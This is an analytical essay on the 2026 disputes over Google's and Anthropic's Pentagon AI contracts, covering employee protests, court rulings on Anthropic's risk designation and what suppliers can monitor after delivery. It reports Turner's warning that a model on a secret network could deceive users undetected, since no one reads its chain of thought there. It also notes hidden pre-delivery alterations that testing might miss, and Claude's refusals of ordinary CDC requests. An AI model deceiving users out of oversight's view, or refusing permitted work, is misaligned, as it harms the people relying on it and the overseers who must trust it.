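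The signatories knew that Google had proposed contract language on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they didn't think it could work. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), they pointed to a Pentagon policy against letting outside bodies impose controls on its AI systems. One organizer called classified work "by definition opaque." Another wanted Google to refuse it entirely "for now," which leaves open accepting it later if someone finds a way to check such work. In their letter, the signatories also asked for disclosure of current defense contracts and a standing ethics board with employee members, according to Quartz (2026).

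This argument is more careful than a general objection to war. A promise about surveillance is worth little to an employee who could never learn that someone had broken it. Cleared inspectors and congressional committees can examine secret programs, so "nobody" is too strong, but they don't report to Google or its staff. But the employees' position would also require Google to refuse classified translation and aircraft maintenance work, which the signatories have little reason to fear.

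Some critics wanted restrictions short of a ban on all classified contracts. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he signed the letter even though he thought such a ban was the wrong line to draw. He had written a 25-page alternative that would have required human control over each use of force and banned AI profiling of people not already under investigation. A neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, would have checked compliance. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred it to senior policy staff. They never gave him an assessment, and he left Google in June.

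Turner also warned that, whatever commanders intend, a model on a secret network might mislead its users without anyone noticing, and could do great damage there. Developers often look for deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's staff couldn't read it on a secret network, and Turner doubted that the military would have people trained to do so.

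Under contracts signed in July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were to forecast the risks of frontier models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to relying on suppliers at all. She told The Intercept that companies judging their own products have a conflict of interest, and she wanted independent assessments.

The protest had little visible effect on the contract. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, a quarter of the Maven total. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs and tighter control of internal communication had made it harder for staff to organize. Fortune (2026) reported that employees in DeepMind's London office sought union recognition and asked Google to restore its old weapons pledge and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

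In June, René Mayrhofer, the director responsible for Android platform security, resigned. In a farewell note titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass," he called his departure "unavoidable" after the Pentagon deal, according to Business Today (2026). He also accused management of abandoning its climate goals. Turner knew of no one else who had left over the deal by then. By October the BBC was reporting further departures, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*.

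### Where the four views depend on facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no document will resolve it. But each side also relies on factual claims, and four of them are open to checking:

- What can a supplier see or stop once its model is running on a military system? The Pentagon fears interference, while Google's employees fear that the company will be blind and powerless.
- Do contractual limits endanger the military's supply of a model? Thayer thinks they create a risk even when the supplier has no hostile intent, and Anthropic thinks a narrow limit agreed in advance does not.
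- What does a security approval show about a model? The government had cleared Claude for sensitive work before it called Anthropic a risk, and Anthropic considered that same model too unreliable for autonomous weapons.
- Does one supplier's refusal change what the military does, or does the work simply go to a competitor?

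## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

### What a supplier can see or stop after delivery

Once a Claude Gov model is running on a military system, Anthropic can't read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed in its order of August 27, 2026. They come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who has an interest in the case. But the Pentagon didn't contradict him, though it knows its own systems and had good reason to do so. It also backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

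Anthropic hands over a finished model, either to the department or to a prime contractor. The model doesn't change with use, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the department decides when to install it. Before installation, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its behavior with model baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests.

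The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can spot harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a tool that gives prompts a risk score. The tool can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy therefore restricts the military only by contract. If an officer used Claude to profile Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably find out only from a leak, a lawsuit or a customer.

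Customers sometimes ask before using a model for a restricted purpose. In September 2025, Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement who wanted to use its models for tasks its policy forbids, including surveillance of US citizens. A rule that the supplier can't enforce technically still restrains contractors who ask permission, but it doesn't stop users who don't ask.

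The Pentagon's remaining worry is about changes made to a model before delivery. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model to suit its own moral views. Any developer could do this, and testing could miss it, because testers can try only a sample of prompts and a hidden rule might apply only to rare ones. Still, the government gave the court no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it didn't claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found anything malicious.

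These findings may not apply to Google, because it both makes Gemini and runs the computers that host it. Anthropic makes Claude Gov, but another company, such as Amazon, runs the computers. In the table, the Claude column gives the court's findings, except in the last row, and the Gemini columns are inferences from how Google hosts the model.

| What the model's maker can do | Claude Gov | Gemini in Google's ordinary US regions | Gemini on an air-gapped system |
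|---|---|---|---|
| Read users' prompts | No | Possibly, depending on encryption, access rules and the contract | Not remotely |
| Shut down or replace a running model | No | Yes, technically | Not remotely |
| Shape the model's behavior before delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decline to supply the next version | Yes, unless a contract or the law compels it | Same | Same |

The Pentagon's fear that a supplier could switch off a model in use therefore applies more to Google's ordinary cloud than to Claude Gov. Google runs the machines in that cloud, though it would have strong commercial and legal reasons not to switch a model off. On an air-gapped system, Google is in much the same position as Anthropic, and Google's employees are right that the company couldn't watch for misuse there.

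Outsiders could check much of this if Google and the Pentagon published the access terms of their classified agreement. If the Pentagon keeps the risk scores for Claude Gov, an inspector with the right clearance could check them for signs of forbidden use without Anthropic's help.

### Whether contractual limits endanger supply

Two courts reached opposite results on Anthropic's exclusion within a month of each other. Hegseth had based the exclusion on two laws in March. Anthropic challenged his use of one before Judge Rita Lin in California. It had to challenge his use of the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole power to review such cases.

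| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, on information technology across federal agencies |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
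| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had notice beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The law also required Hegseth to consider milder measures, and she found that he hadn't properly done so, although the Pentagon could have used its normal purchasing powers to remove Claude. He also had to explain to Congress why milder measures wouldn't work, but none of the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees included that explanation.

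The law before the appeals court is worded more broadly. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The majority read "manipulate" in the statute to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control," and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow," according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology trade group that had filed on Anthropic's side.

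Neither definition requires bad intent. The majority said the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic controls how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and when Claude refuses, it denies the user a function. On this reading, Anthropic's openness about the restrictions and its good intentions make no difference.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the statute's text and legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described a different kind of threat.

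Henderson's reading seems better. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and general words at the end of a list usually take their meaning from the words before them. The majority's reading would also cover far more than Anthropic. Google also trains Gemini to refuse some requests, so under that reading it would be protected mainly by the Pentagon finding its restrictions acceptable. But the majority has a fair point about the text, since Congress wrote "any person," not "an adversary."

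The difference in wording can't explain the whole conflict, because the two courts also disagreed about what happened. Katsas wrote that a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Lin found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor, but saw no sign that anyone had tried to stop it. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. A commander might still dislike hearing such a question during an operation, but the question is weak evidence that Anthropic would have cut off supply.

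Accounts of refusals also differ. Anthropic said in February that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had "not affected a single government mission." Katsas wrote that restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Both statements can be true, because a model can refuse a request because of its general safety training even when the contract allows the task. If that is what happened, removing the two exceptions from the contract would not have prevented the refusals. The law enforcement requests that Semafor described are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, unless "mission" excludes work that never began.

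The government itself caused the largest known interruption to the supply of Claude. Within about a week of Trump's order, GSA, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had suspended or blocked access. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon can rightly reply that it is better for the customer to choose when service stops than for the supplier to do so. But a contract could address that problem by listing the limits precisely, requiring the supplier to keep the service running during a dispute, and avoiding exceptions that depend on a phone call.

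The D.C. Circuit's decision may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

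For now, contractors have to plan for the current ruling. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

A rehearing could settle what the statute means, but it would not show whether usage limits have harmed military work. To determine that, someone would need to review refusals by Claude Gov specifically, identify those caused by the two limits, and find out how each one affected the user's work.

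### Whether security approval shows that a model is fit for the task

A model can be secure without being useful. In the best public example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. A model trained for the general public may treat a disease agency's ordinary questions as a threat.

Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously or even negligently, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. But the government repeatedly cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

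A security assessor could have examined the service thoroughly and still missed this problem. The assessor also would not notice if a model left a serious symptom out of a summary of patient complaints.

In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon approved Claude for work at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic also received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. These decisions were good evidence that the government trusted the company and the hosting arrangements with sensitive information, but no evidence that Claude could reliably choose a target.

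The Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model are much closer to what is needed, because they use prompts that resemble real work. Even then, a model's performance on one job is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. Anthropic said it had received only positive feedback from government customers on Claude's performance, but it still considered the model too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. These positions are compatible because an analyst can check a summary of an intelligence report before anyone acts on it, while an autonomous weapon would act without that check.

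Some judges gave a lot of weight to AI's general unpredictability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." These concerns are reasonable, but they apply equally to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so they are a poor basis for singling out one supplier. They are reasons to test every model on the job it will do.

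The Pentagon could easily test Michael's estimate of how much time Gemini saves GenAI.mil users on an annual report to Congress. It could give two groups the same report to draft, one with Gemini and one without, then count the hours and have reviewers look for errors without knowing which group wrote which draft. Its inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, could publish the results. Such a trial would show more about Gemini's fitness for office work than its IL5 approval or the number of people who have logged in.

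### Whether one supplier's refusal changes anything

The speed of competitors' agreements supports the view that a refusal mostly moves the work to another company. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Google signed two months later. Hegseth had already told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from."

However, an agreement does not by itself provide a working replacement. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1. She also told officials to write the ban into current and future contracts. The long deadline suggests that the Pentagon did not expect to replace Claude overnight. It also fits poorly with the claim that Claude was an urgent danger.

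ChatGPT and Grok became available on GenAI.mil on August 31, one day before the deadline. But Claude had never been on that portal, so adding them doesn't show that the military had replaced Claude where it was in use. On classified networks, the general rollout of frontier models was still only planned in September. Some offices may have lost a tool for months, and others may have switched easily. An account from the Pentagon of what it removed, what replaced it and how long each change took would show how much Anthropic's refusal disrupted the military's work.

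The government also remained interested in Anthropic's newer technology. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which would use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and gave government partners access. Ten days later, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Judge Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so if the reports were right, one part of the department was adopting Mythos while another was removing Claude.

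Lin took this as evidence that the government didn't really fear sabotage. It also suggests that a supplier can refuse some work and keep other government business if it has a model that officials particularly want. But the example is limited because defensive cybersecurity involves neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons, so neither side had to give up its position.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's stand changed the terms its competitors received. The public dispute may have helped OpenAI and Google get their reported clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons, or they may have asked for those clauses anyway. Drafts from before and after February 27 would help answer this.

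OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not present the agreement as giving his staff a say in military operations. Techdirt quotes a partial transcript, obtained by CNBC, in which he mentioned military action in Iran and Venezuela and told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

The Pentagon has good reasons to want several suppliers, including protection against outages and high prices. Having more suppliers also reduces what any one of them can achieve by refusing a particular use of its models. They would have more influence if they all refused the same use, but the treatment of Anthropic makes that less likely. The other suppliers can see that Anthropic feared the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

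A limit set by Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, so one company's refusal would matter less. It would also answer the Pentagon's objection to private vetoes, though in the spring of 2026 Congress was far from passing such a limit. Even with such a law, cleared inspectors or congressional committees would have to check how the military used its models on secret networks, because the suppliers can't.
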